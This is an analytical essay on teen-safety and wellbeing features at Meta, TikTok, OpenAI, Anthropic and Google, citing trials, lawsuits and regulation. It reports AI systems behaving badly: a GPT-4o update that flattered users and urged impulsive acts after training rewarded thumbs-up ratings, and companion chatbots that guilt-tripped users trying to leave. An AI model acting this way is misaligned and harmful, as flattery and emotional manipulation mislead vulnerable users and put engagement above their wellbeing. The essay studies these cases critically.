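In September 2024 Meta began moving teenagers on Instagram into Teen Accounts. These are private by default, restrict who can message the user, mute notifications from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., and show a reminder to leave the app after an hour. Anyone under 16 needs a parent's permission to loosen the settings, so the rules are, as written, stricter than TikTok's prompt. Meta announced the accounts just before an important congressional session on the Kids Online Safety Act, a bill it had lobbied against.

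Arturo Béjar, a former Meta employee and whistleblower, tested Meta's teen accounts with Cybersecurity for Democracy, a research group at New York University and Northeastern University. Between March and July 2025, they tested 47 of the 53 safety features that Meta lists for teenagers. They set up accounts posing as teenagers, parents and strangers, and tried to make each feature work or to get around it.

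Fairplay's *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025) gives the results:

| Rating | Features | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Red: ineffective or no longer available | 30 | 64% |
| Yellow: reduced harm, with notable limitations | 9 | 19% |
| Green: worked as advertised | 8 | 17% |

Five of the seven time-related features failed. The testers used Instagram late at night and never saw the promised "nighttime nudges". They found no trace of "Take a Break", a reminder that Meta had promoted heavily and still listed. A teenager who wanted notifications only for friends' messages had to work through 50 switches on 10 screens. Only a supervising parent could set a firm time limit. The overnight muting generally worked.

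Meta said that the report misrepresented its efforts on teen safety, according to TribLive. The groups behind the report have a stake in the result, since Fairplay and two organisations that bereaved parents helped to found were campaigning for new laws, as the report disclosed. The 64% figure gives every feature equal weight and combines features Meta had dropped with ones that never worked. The tests used only a handful of accounts, so they can't prove that no teenager got a night-time nudge.

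Still, the testers published their method and scoring rules, and Meta has the data to show how many teenagers saw each reminder and what they did next. Instagram also doesn't seem unusually bad. The Social Science Research Council describes a later test of four platforms in which 51 of 86 child safety features were broken, hard to find in settings or missing.

Both tests measured whether the companies had kept their promises, not whether teenagers were better off. The disappearance of "Take a Break" matters most for chatbots, because the feature is nearly the same as ChatGPT's break reminder. A company can remove a pop-up as easily as it added it, and outsiders may not notice unless they check.

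### Limits that people could not simply dismiss

Time limits can reduce app use when they are hard to override. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) reports a randomised experiment with American adults, which had 1,933 participants according to a later brief, the Hamilton Project's *Digital addiction* (2026). The researchers gave some participants a function that let them set a daily limit for each app on their phones. Participants who reached a limit usually could not override it immediately. On average, people with the function spent about 22 minutes (16%) less per day on the apps in the study than people without it.

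The researchers also offered some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their social media use over three weeks. These participants still used social media less after the payments stopped, which suggests that the use is partly habit. Allcott and colleagues estimate that addiction accounts for about a third of social media use.

The 22-minute drop is also more encouraging than an equal drop caused by a broken app, because people chose the limits themselves. They presumably gave up mostly time they already regretted.

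| Measure | Who turned it on | How to get past it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok's prompt | Company, by default | Type in a passcode | 1.5 minutes less a day |
| Hidden likes, optional | User | Change a setting | 0.72% hid likes |
| Hidden likes, default | Company | Change a setting | 35% kept likes hidden |
| Limits in the experiment | User | Usually wait | 22 minutes less a day |

These studies involved different people and apps, so the table is not a fair comparison, but the delay is probably the most important difference between the two time limits. Someone who sets a limit in the morning wants something different at 11 p.m., halfway through a video. TikTok's passcode let them override the limit in a few seconds, whereas a delay gives the urge to keep watching time to pass. The experimental limits also covered each app on the phone, so people could limit their use of several services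 at once.

Making people wait before they can loosen a limit is not always enough to make the limit effective. Paf's gambling customers had to wait a week to raise their deposit limits, yet prompting them to set one did not detectably reduce their losses. But many of them seldom gambled, whereas most people in the phone experiment presumably used these apps every day.

Teenagers may also be harder to help in this way. TikTok found that a dashboard showing minors how long they had spent on the app did not change their use, which an internal document attributed to their lack of the "executive function" needed for self-control. If that is right, a 13-year-old's time limit should probably be on by default, and only a parent should be able to lift it. ChatGPT's parent-set quiet hours are closer to this than its break reminders.

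A small team of economists built firmer time limits, so TikTok and Meta could have built them too. Offering them would have been a sign of real commitment, because it would have cost the companies revenue.

### From voluntary tools to courts and an age limit

Instagram launched its first time-management tools in August 2018, including a "Daily Limit" that was only a reminder. No country enforced a national minimum age of 16 for social media accounts until more than seven years later.

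American courts acted before Congress did. Massachusetts sued Meta in 2023 and Kentucky sued TikTok in 2024, both under consumer protection law, which let them treat ineffective safety features as deception. In March 2026, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had broken state consumer protection law by misleading people about children's safety. A day later, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a lawsuit by a young woman who said she became addicted to their apps as a child. These verdicts make it riskier to advertise a safety feature that doesn't work, but they don't require companies to build effective ones.

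Australia went further and, since 10 December 2025, has required certain social media services to take reasonable steps to keep Australians under 16 from holding accounts. Children and parents face no penalty, according to CADE's *eSafety finds early decline in under-16 social media account ownership*. Companies that systematically fail to comply can be fined up to A$49.5 million (about US$35 million), and in June 2026 the government announced plans to double the maximum.

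The country's online safety regulator, eSafety, is following more than 4,000 children and family members for two years. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) covers the first three months.

| Children under 16 | December 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Had a social media account | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Used social media, with or without an account | 85.9% | 81.5% |

The share of children with accounts fell by about 10 percentage points, but the share using social media fell by only 4. If everyone with an account also used it, the share using social media without an account rose from 33.5% to 39.4%. That could leave some of them worse off, because parental controls and teen settings generally work through an account. FBC News' *Most Australian teens still on social media* (2026) reports that most children aged 10 to 15 were using social media as often as before, and that their parents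 knew less about it.

A smaller study from the University of Newcastle in Australia followed 408 people aged 12 to 17 and found much the same. More than 85% of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026). Some 15% to 19% of the adolescents reported using a fake account, and 9% to 29% had used someone else's.

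One advantage of the Newcastle study is that it included people too old for the ban. Daily use rose among those over 16, held steady at ages 12 and 13, and fell slightly at 14 and 15. Without the law, use might have risen among younger teenagers too, in which case a simple before-and-after comparison understates the law's effect. This is only weak evidence, because the study had so few participants.

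### Whether a ban is worth having

Most children have so far got around Australia's ban, as opponents say they would with any ban, but many did not have to try very hard. The Next Web's *Most Australian teens are still on social media* reports that around half of the teenagers still on the apps said nobody had checked their age. The early results therefore show more about whether the companies complied than about what an enforced age limit would do. eSafety blamed weak age checks, and by October 2026 it was preparing to take Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube to court (Stanciuc, 2026, *Social media ban*).

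Even if the regulator wins, a fine of A$49.5 million is small for the largest platforms, which may hope to keep young users for decades.

Some children also moved to other platforms. Reddit use rose, but Holt (2026), in *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far*, reported no statistically significant change in children's use of AI chatbots. That is reassuring for anyone who feared that children would replace Instagram with a companion chatbot, but it is weak evidence because it covers only three months of a ban that children could get around.

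The more serious objection to a ban is that teenagers benefit from social media. They use it to keep up with friends and to find people who share their interests or troubles, and those who are isolated at home or school may lose the most. The Harvard case study also cites several research teams that found little evidence linking social media use to poor mental health. If the average harm is small, a ban could easily do more harm than good, though social media could still seriously harm a minority.

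Supporters can answer that a child gives up less when the rule applies to everyone. A teenager who leaves Instagram alone loses touch with everyone still there, but if the whole class leaves together, they can make other plans. British bakers were in a similar position with salt, which none of them wanted to cut alone. But the argument depends on most children leaving. About 80% of Australian children under 16 were still using social media in March, so the few who obeyed the rule were giving up nearly as much as if they had left alone.

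## Features for adult users at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

OpenAI introduced most of its wellbeing features for adults after an update to ChatGPT went wrong. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model, that was noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

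### Why OpenAI released a flattering model

OpenAI trains its chatbots partly by scoring a model's answers and adjusting the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines measures such as whether an answer is correct, safe and well liked. The April update added a measure based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main part of the score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

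Suppose an honest answer scores 8 out of 10 on the main measure and 5 on how much users like it, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If the main measure counts for 80% of the total score, the honest answer scores higher, at 7.4 to 6.6. If the two measures count equally, the flattering answer scores higher, at 7.5 to 6.5, and training pushes the model towards flattery even though nobody chose that.

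OpenAI had a chance to catch sycophancy in a new version of ChatGPT before releasing it. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Four employees said that users in a trial preferred the new version and were more likely to return to it daily. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought it felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate the user. OpenAI's pre-release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI released the new version based on the users' reactions, and later called this "the wrong call".

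OpenAI withdrew the update but went back to a version from late March that was also sycophantic. The company did not want to lose that version's gains in maths, science and coding, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, so the version remained the default for hundreds of millions of people.

OpenAI promised to block future launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even when trials with users look good. This promise is more precise than most because it covers the case in which it would be hard to keep. But outsiders rarely learn what a company's testers said before a launch, so they would struggle to tell if OpenAI broke it.

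### Better answers, and what OpenAI did not measure

A company can report that its chatbot gives better answers on tests, that people use a feature, or that the feature helps them. Nearly all of OpenAI's published figures measure the quality of its chatbot's answers.

OpenAI published no figures with the break reminders it introduced in August 2025. It said it would keep adjusting them so that they "feel natural and helpful", but did not say how it would measure that. A similar pop-up on an Austrian gambling site ended about 1 in 100 long sessions. OpenAI already tests new models on small groups of users, so it could easily withhold the reminder from a random group and compare how long people in each group chat, how they sleep and whether they come back an hour later.

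OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (September 2025) describes the company's new advisers, a council of experts on wellbeing and a network of more than 250 physicians. The council advises but has no veto, which OpenAI acknowledges by writing that it "remains accountable for the choices we make". In October OpenAI announced that adults would soon be able to have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that the council had not yet considered how these might affect users.

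OpenAI also started moving some conversations to a slower reasoning model when its software detected acute distress, whichever model the user had picked. The company's tests had shown that reasoning models follow safety rules more consistently.

The largest change was the GPT-5 update, which OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) dates to 3 October. OpenAI tested the updated model on more than 1,000 difficult conversations of each kind and used software to mark the answers. The table shows the share of answers that met the company's standards.

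| Subject of the conversation | Previous GPT-5 | October update |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 27% | 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 50% | 97% |

OpenAI chose these conversations because they were likely to produce bad answers, so the low scores in the first column do not mean that GPT-5 usually failed people in distress.

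Outside researchers confirmed some of the improvement. In October 2025 Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford University found that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems and gave more specific advice. The Stanford group's main criticism was that GPT-5 missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. A laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) also found that GPT-5 did much better in simulated crises, but still responded poorly to people who felt addicted to chatbots.

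That weakness matters because people in serious trouble often talk to ChatGPT for a long time. In August 2025, OpenAI was sued by the parents of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT for weeks before he died. OpenAI then acknowledged that its safeguards could degrade in long conversations. In October it estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in such conversations.

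Seven months later, OpenAI reported further progress in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026). ChatGPT now keeps short, temporary notes on signs of danger in earlier chats and uses them if a later request looks risky. OpenAI says the new training and notes improved "safe-response performance" by 50% in long conversations involving suicide or self-harm, and by 39% when the signs were spread over several conversations.

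These percentages are hard to interpret without the starting scores. If the share of safe answers rose by half, it was at most 67% before, well short of the 95% that OpenAI had reported in October. This is probably because the newer test was harder, not because the chatbot had become worse, but it means that neither figure shows how often ChatGPT fails a person in danger.

### Trusted contacts

OpenAI said in August 2025 that it planned to let users connect to trusted contacts, announced the feature in February 2026 and began releasing it on 7 May. An adult user can nominate another adult, who has a week to accept. If software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start that conversation. A small team of trained people then reviews the case, aiming to do so within an hour. If they agree that the risk is serious, the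 contact gets a short message that says self-harm came up and suggests checking in, without quoting the chat.

Trusted Contact is much more substantial than a pop-up, since OpenAI has to pay reviewers and a person outside the company learns that something is wrong. It could plausibly save lives. But OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) gives no estimate of how many people would use it, how many emergencies the software would miss or how many alerts would be mistaken.

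OpenAI's feature may get little use. Only about 8% of gamblers use optional limits, by one estimate, and fewer than 1% of Instagram users hid their like counts when they had to find the setting. People who plan ahead and have someone to nominate are probably the most likely to sign up, while isolated users may have nobody to name. A user who fears an alert might also stop mentioning suicide to the chatbot, or move to another one. OpenAI would need to offer the feature prominently to a random group of users to learn its overall effect.

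OpenAI took this step under pressure. *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced the feature alongside news that a Californian court had combined several lawsuits over ChatGPT and mental health, and that more were expected. No law required the feature, so it was voluntary in the sense used here, but a company concerned only with its defence in court might also have built it.

### How many users are in distress

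OpenAI deserves credit for publishing estimates that were bound to produce bad headlines. The numbers of people in the table are based on 800 million weekly users, the figure in the New York Times report.

| Possible sign in a given week | Share of users | People |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

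Some people appear in more than one row. The estimates also depend on software that looks for rare events, and it both misses real cases and flags false ones. Suppose that 50 of every 100,000 users are in a crisis, and the software finds 40 of them but wrongly flags 30 other users. It would report 70 people, or 0.07%, though more than two fifths of them would not be in a crisis.

These figures also do not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. Many people in any population of this size have psychosis or think about suicide, and some of them will talk to a chatbot about it. The evidence that ChatGPT made some people worse comes from individual cases. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that The New York Times had found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. Those cases are alarming, but journalists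 found them by looking for harm, so the cases cannot show how common such harm is.

### The OpenAI and MIT trial

The best evidence on how chatbot use affects wellbeing comes from a four-week experiment that MIT and OpenAI published in March 2025, before any of these features existed. For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice with personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

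Participants answered questionnaires about loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use (compulsive use that harms the rest of a person's life). The table shows how groups differed at the end, adjusted for their earlier answers and how long they used the chatbot. A negative number is a better result.

| Comparison | Loneliness | Emotional dependence | Problematic use |
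|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice against text | −0.04 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Engaging voice against text | −0.03 | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| Personal topics against open-ended chat | +0.03 | −0.06 | −0.03 |

These differences are all statistically significant, but they are tiny on scales of 1 to 4 or 1 to 5. The trial gives little support for the common expectation that a warm, humanlike voice would make users more dependent.

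The comparison holds usage time constant, however, so it leaves out any harm the voice does by keeping people talking for longer. People with the engaging voice chatted for 6.2 minutes a day on average, compared with 4.4 minutes for those using text.

That could be important, since people who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialised less. But Fang and colleagues did not randomly assign how long people chatted beyond the minimum, so heavy use may have made people lonelier, or people who were becoming lonelier may have chatted more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain why average loneliness and time with other people both fell slightly over the four weeks.

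The average participant used ChatGPT for about five minutes a day and the heaviest user for 28. Some of the people in the New York Times cases talked to it for many hours a day, so the trial could easily have missed the kind of harm behind the lawsuits. The trial tested voices and topics on GPT-4o, so it can't show whether break reminders, the GPT-5 update or trusted contacts help anyone. But it shows that such a test is feasible, and OpenAI could repeat the experiment, giving only some participants the later safeguards.

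A second study in the same project suggests that averages hide the users of most concern. OpenAI used software to analyse nearly 40 million interactions and found that most showed no signs of emotional engagement. MIT Media Lab and OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* reports that even among heavy users of the voice feature, only a small group often had emotional conversations. People in this group were more likely to call ChatGPT a friend.

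People's reasons for using a chatbot may matter more for their wellbeing than how long they use it. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who use Character.AI. More intensive use was associated with higher wellbeing overall, but people who mainly wanted companionship reported lower wellbeing, especially if they used it intensively or confided in it a lot. People with fewer friends and relatives were more likely to want companionship, so this may be partly a selection effect. A break reminder based on session length would appear for people who are programming as well as for people who are lonely.

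### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic and Google have concentrated on how their chatbots, Claude and Gemini, respond to users. Claude shows a banner with helplines when software detects a risk of suicide or self-harm, and Gemini directs people who mention suicide to crisis lines.

Anthropic reported in December 2025 that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of simulated long conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 56% for the earlier Opus 4.1. In a harder test, where the model had to take over real conversations that older versions had handled badly or ambiguously, it scored 70%. Anthropic's main contribution on dependence was a June 2025 study of Claude conversations, which classed 2.9% of them as emotional support or advice and fewer than 0.5% as companionship or roleplay. Like OpenAI's analysis, the study covers how people use the product but not what happens to them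 afterwards.

Google said that Gemini 3, released in November 2025, was less sycophantic than its predecessor, but gave no figure in the announcement. Researchers at Google DeepMind had warned in 2024 that people could become emotionally dependent on AI assistants.

Claude's 86% and GPT-5's 91% cannot be used to rank the companies, because each company wrote or selected its own test conversations and marked the results by its own rules. Anthropic's early test for sycophancy is better evidence that it took the problem seriously, because it came three years before the public scandal. But it does not show that users of Claude are better off than users of ChatGPT. To compare the three chatbots, someone outside the companies would have to test them all on the same long conversations.

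### Does OpenAI seek attention?

OpenAI says that it does not measure success by time spent, and that customers will keep subscribing if ChatGPT is useful. The April 2025 update is the clearest evidence against taking this at face value. OpenAI may not have been trying to lengthen sessions, but after users responded well to the new model, in part by returning more often, it released the model even though its own specialists distrusted it. Daily use can be a sign that a product is useful, as OpenAI says, but in this case it was also a sign that the model was flattering users.

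OpenAI's later handling of GPT-4o is more ambiguous. When GPT-5 replaced it in August 2025, many users complained that the new model was cold and that they had lost a friend. Within days, Altman restored GPT-4o for paying customers. Critics can fairly say that OpenAI was selling access to a model with known problems. But taking away a chatbot that people depend on can also hurt them, as the lawyer Meetali Jain warned when Character.AI cut off teenagers. Many adults also liked GPT-4o without being harmed by it.

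OpenAI finally retired GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, over further protests. By then 0.1% of users chose it on a given day, which *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) estimates was about 100,000 people. A psychologist told Fortune that some of them might grieve as they would for a friend. OpenAI lost some loyal customers by retiring the model, but so few people still used it that the decision reveals little about what the company would give up for users' wellbeing.

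Growth still mattered to OpenAI. Only about two months after GPT-5's release, Turley declared a "Code Orange" over competition and the safer model's unpopularity. OpenAI has since let users choose a friendlier personality and adjust its warmth. That may be a sensible compromise, since a safe chatbot can't protect users who leave it for a worse one. It could also bring back some of the attachment that the safer model had reduced, and OpenAI is well placed to check whether it has.

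Advertising has made OpenAI's assurances harder to rely on. On 31 August 2026, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put advertising revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion, less than 200 days after launch. In early December the chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, gave a rate of $3 billion, up from $2 billion before the holidays, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). The $3 billion rate followed a spike around the Cyber Monday sales, so it may not last.

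How OpenAI charges for advertisements affects how much it gains from users' attention. Advertisers can pay by view or by click, according to OpenAI's guide. If OpenAI charges by view, more conversations give it more places to show advertisements. If it charges by click, someone who asks for accounting software and clicks on one advertisement may earn OpenAI more than a lonely person who talks all night and buys nothing. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT ads just went cost-per-click* nevertheless describes click pricing as tying revenue to engagement, since people can only click on advertisements while using the product.

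According to a column in Advisor Perspectives (2026), OpenAI's promise not to optimise for time spent is the hardest of its advertising pledges to keep. It is also the hardest to check, because only OpenAI knows what its engineers reward when they train a model or choose between two versions. The chance of detection, *p* in the earlier formula, is therefore low. Anthropic's promise in February 2026 to keep Claude free of advertisements is easier to enforce, because any user would notice an advertisement. It was also cheaper to make, because Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses and developers and used the promise in its own advertising.

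Return visits have influenced at least one OpenAI decision that harmed users, so the claim that the company has no interest in holding people's attention is too strong. But the evidence does not show that OpenAI pursues attention whatever the consequences. It released GPT-5 even though the model was less flattering than the one it replaced. OpenAI could make its promise more credible by letting an outside auditor see which measures its staff use to choose between models.

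### Chatbots that resist a goodbye

Some companion apps do try to keep people from leaving. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six of them. GPT-4o played a user who exchanged four messages with a companion and then said goodbye. The study collected 200 replies from each app, and two people judged whether each reply was manipulative, for example by making the user feel guilty or ignoring the goodbye.

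PolyBuzz's chatbots did this in 59% of cases, Talkie's in 57%, Replika's in 31%, Character.AI's in 26.5% and Chai's in 13.5%, an average of 37.4%. Flourish, a wellness app run by a company with a legal commitment to public benefit, never did. So a companion can let people leave, but one app isn't enough to prove that its company's legal form was the reason.

The researchers then tested whether these replies work. They had 1,161 American adults talk to a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes, say goodbye and receive one of six replies at random. They could then leave immediately or chat for up to 10 more minutes.

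| Jessie's reply | Extra seconds | Extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| A polite goodbye | 16 | 0.2 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 42 | 0.9 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 |
| A complaint about getting no answer | 55 | 1.5 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 |
| A hint that she has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 |

Every manipulative reply kept people longer than the polite one. The study's headline result, up to 14 times as much engagement, sounds dramatic because people who got a polite goodbye hardly wrote anything more, but the most effective reply added less than a minute and a half. That might still be worth a lot to an app with millions of users, particularly if it works every night.

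The hint kept people talking by making them curious, and the other replies drew out extra messages partly by making people angry. People did not stay out of enjoyment. In the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, about three quarters of people repeated that they wanted to leave, many of them politely, even to a chatbot that had pretended to grab them. A company that counted only messages would have recorded these conversations as successes.

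The experiment was artificial in some ways. Participants were paid, had to say goodbye when the researchers told them to, and had known Jessie for only 15 minutes. Someone who has had a companion for two years might feel much guiltier about leaving, or might have learned to ignore the pleading.

The audit does not prove that the companies designed these replies either. Users create the characters on some of the apps, and a model trained on fiction may produce clingy romantic replies that no one intended. But a company that tests its product can find such replies as easily as the researchers did, and must then choose whether to keep them.

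De Freitas and colleagues also found, in a later experiment, that manipulative replies made people more inclined to abandon the app and criticise it to others. This partly supports OpenAI's argument that holding people's attention is bad business in the long run. But a company whose app loses most of its users within months anyway may care more about prolonging each session.

The study did not include ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, so it is not evidence that they behave this way. Anyone with an account could test this by saying goodbye to each of them a few hundred times. Repeating the test after every major update would show whether the companies' growth targets had begun to change the replies.

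## ChatGPT's parental controls and teen mode

Between September 2025 and August 2026, OpenAI gave ChatGPT parental controls, software that estimates users' ages, and a separate mode for teenagers. Outside testers ran the same prompts before and after the teen mode's launch, which provides unusually good evidence of what it changed.

### The Raine lawsuit

Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco on 26 August. They say in the lawsuit that Adam first used ChatGPT for schoolwork and that it became his "closest confidant" over thousands of interactions (Fortune, 2025). They allege that the chatbot encouraged his suicide and helped him plan it.

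The complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025) alleges that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but that nothing ended the conversations or alerted his parents. If so, OpenAI could detect the danger but had no system for acting on it. OpenAI may be able to answer some of these allegations. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* (2026) reported in December that families were still pursuing lawsuits against the company.

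The family asked the court to order eight changes. The table compares five of them with what OpenAI had introduced by October 2026.

| What the family asked for | What OpenAI introduced |
|---|---|
| Mandatory age verification | Software that estimates age, with identity checks for adults it wrongly flags |
| Parental consent and controls for all minors | Controls for families that link their accounts |
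| Reports to parents when a minor expresses suicidal thoughts | Alerts in some high-risk situations, for linked accounts |
| An automatic end to conversations about self-harm methods | Refusals and referrals, after which the conversation can continue |
| Quarterly audits by an independent monitor | Results of OpenAI's own tests |

OpenAI moved towards most of these demands, but its versions usually depend on a family opting in or on the company's own judgement. Some of the weaker versions are defensible, because mandatory age verification would make every adult prove their age, and a mandatory report could put a child with a violent parent in more danger. Independent audits would have no such drawback for users.

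OpenAI launched parental controls on 29 September, 34 days after the Raines sued. It may already have been working on them, so the timing does not prove that the lawsuit prompted them. Linking a parent's and a teenager's accounts turned on stricter filters for graphic content, viral challenges, roleplay and extreme beauty ideals, which only a parent could switch off. OpenAI accepted that some alerts to parents would be false alarms, but said it was better to alert a parent than to stay silent.

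Common Sense Media (2025) tested the controls within a month of their launch and rated ChatGPT "High Risk" for teenagers. It considered the chatbot valuable for learning and creativity, but reported that alerts about suicide or self-harm often took more than 24 hours to arrive. It also criticised ChatGPT for ending replies with questions that keep a conversation going.

### Estimating users' ages

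Parental controls don't protect a teenager who registers as an adult. In January 2026 OpenAI began using software to find such accounts, as it had promised in September. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the signals the software uses, including the account's age, the hours when the user is active, patterns of use and the user's stated age. An adult whom the software wrongly flags can regain full access by sending a selfie to Persona, an identity-checking company.

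OpenAI said it would "default to a safer experience" when it was unsure of someone's age. The promise is fairly precise, but outsiders can't see how certain the age estimate is for any account.

OpenAI was also preparing to allow adult content on ChatGPT, as Reuters' *OpenAI rolls out age prediction on ChatGPT* (2026) noted. The plan gave the company a commercial reason to separate adults from children. It also made mistakes more serious, because a teenager whom the software wrongly classifies as an adult could see whatever OpenAI allows adults to see.

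### What OpenAI promised teenagers

In *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (July 2026), OpenAI promised to put teenagers' safety first "even when it may conflict with other goals". It said teenagers who spent a long time in ChatGPT would now get more frequent break reminders. It also began alerting parents when it closed a teenager's linked account over violent threats or acts.

ChatGPT for Teens followed on 18 August. It is a collection of settings and filters, not a separate app, and it applies to anyone who gives an age from 13 to 17 or whom the software judges to be under 18. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) made these main promises:

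- Homework reminders would steer teenagers who wanted a quick answer towards Study Mode, which guides them through a problem step by step.
- Families could set Study Hours, when Study Mode would be on by default.
- Linked parents would get alerts related to eating disorders as well as the existing ones.
- Break reminders would encourage teenagers to step away, and other cues would identify ChatGPT as AI.
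- ChatGPT would avoid romantic language, discourage teenagers from depending on it emotionally, and never suggest that it was conscious or had feelings.
- Stronger default protections would cover self-harm, violence, eating disorders, dangerous activities and sexual content.
- ChatGPT would caution teenagers before they uploaded sensitive images.
- OpenAI would publish more results from its own tests of how its models treat under-18s.

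The promise about feelings is the easiest to check, because anyone with a teen account can ask ChatGPT what it enjoys, while the promise about alerts is much harder to check. On launch day, Torney and Radesky (2026) asked in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* how many families had linked their accounts, how long alerts took to arrive and how often the system missed an emergency. OpenAI answered none of these questions in its announcement.

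Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of teenagers have linked accounts and the system catches half of the emergencies among them. Parents would then hear about 5% of all emergencies. Doubling either number would double that share, so persuading families to link accounts could matter as much as improving the software.

### The before-and-after test

Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT on teen accounts from 13 July to 17 August, then repeated the tests from 25 August to 28 September on accounts with the same registered ages. The institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes more than 4,000 prompts, about half from each period. The institute rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18 and urged OpenAI to keep teenagers off it until it was safe.

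OpenAI checked a draft for factual errors but had no say over the findings, so the test counts as independent. However, the institute takes industry money, including from companies whose products it evaluates. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) reported that OpenAI is one of Common Sense Media's funders, and the two have also worked together on a ballot measure. Because the verdict was harsh, these ties give less reason to doubt it than they would a favourable one.

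The main comparison used 390 mental health prompts on accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists had decided in advance that the answers to 201 of them should include a crisis resource, meaning a hotline, a named type of professional or a general medical service. The table shows how ChatGPT answered those 201 prompts.

| Share of replies that | Before launch | After launch |
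|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred to a specific professional | 68% | 58% |
| Pointed to a general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Gave any of these resources | 77% | 74% |
| Advised involving a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Used urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

The fall from 77% to 74% amounts to about six replies and could easily be due to chance, since chatbots can answer the same prompt differently each time. The fall in hotline mentions, about 20 replies, is harder to attribute to chance. The rise in advice to tell a trusted adult counts in OpenAI's favour, since an adult who knows the teenager can do things that a hotline cannot.

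The changes varied greatly by subject.

| Subject | Named a hotline before | Named a hotline after |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 88% | 77% |
| Psychosis | 64% | 32% |
| Depression | 63% | 3% |
| Mood | 44% | 0% |
| Mania | 25% | 0% |
| Substance use | 4% | 58% |
| Eating disorders | 0% | 0% |

Some of these percentages may be based on few prompts, and a hotline is not always the best referral, since a teenager with depression may need a doctor more. On suicide and self-harm, 88% of replies offered some resource in both periods. That is below the institute's 95% standard, but the teen mode did not cause the shortfall.

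ChatGPT also gave crisis resources in response to 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), although the psychiatrists thought none of the 30 called for them. Teenagers who see too many unnecessary referrals may stop reading them.

### What may have caused the changes

The institute acknowledged that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between July and September, in which case the teen settings might not be responsible for the worse results. Running the same prompts on adult accounts in both periods would have helped isolate the effect of the teen settings, as King and Lenox's comparison with non-members did for the chemical code. If hotline mentions had dropped as much on adult accounts, a model change would be the more likely cause. For a family deciding whether to use ChatGPT in September, though, the quality of the replies mattered more than the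 reason for it.

The institute also did not calculate how often its raters agreed. Raters are unlikely to disagree about whether a reply names a hotline, but they could disagree about tone or whether a prompt called for a crisis resource.

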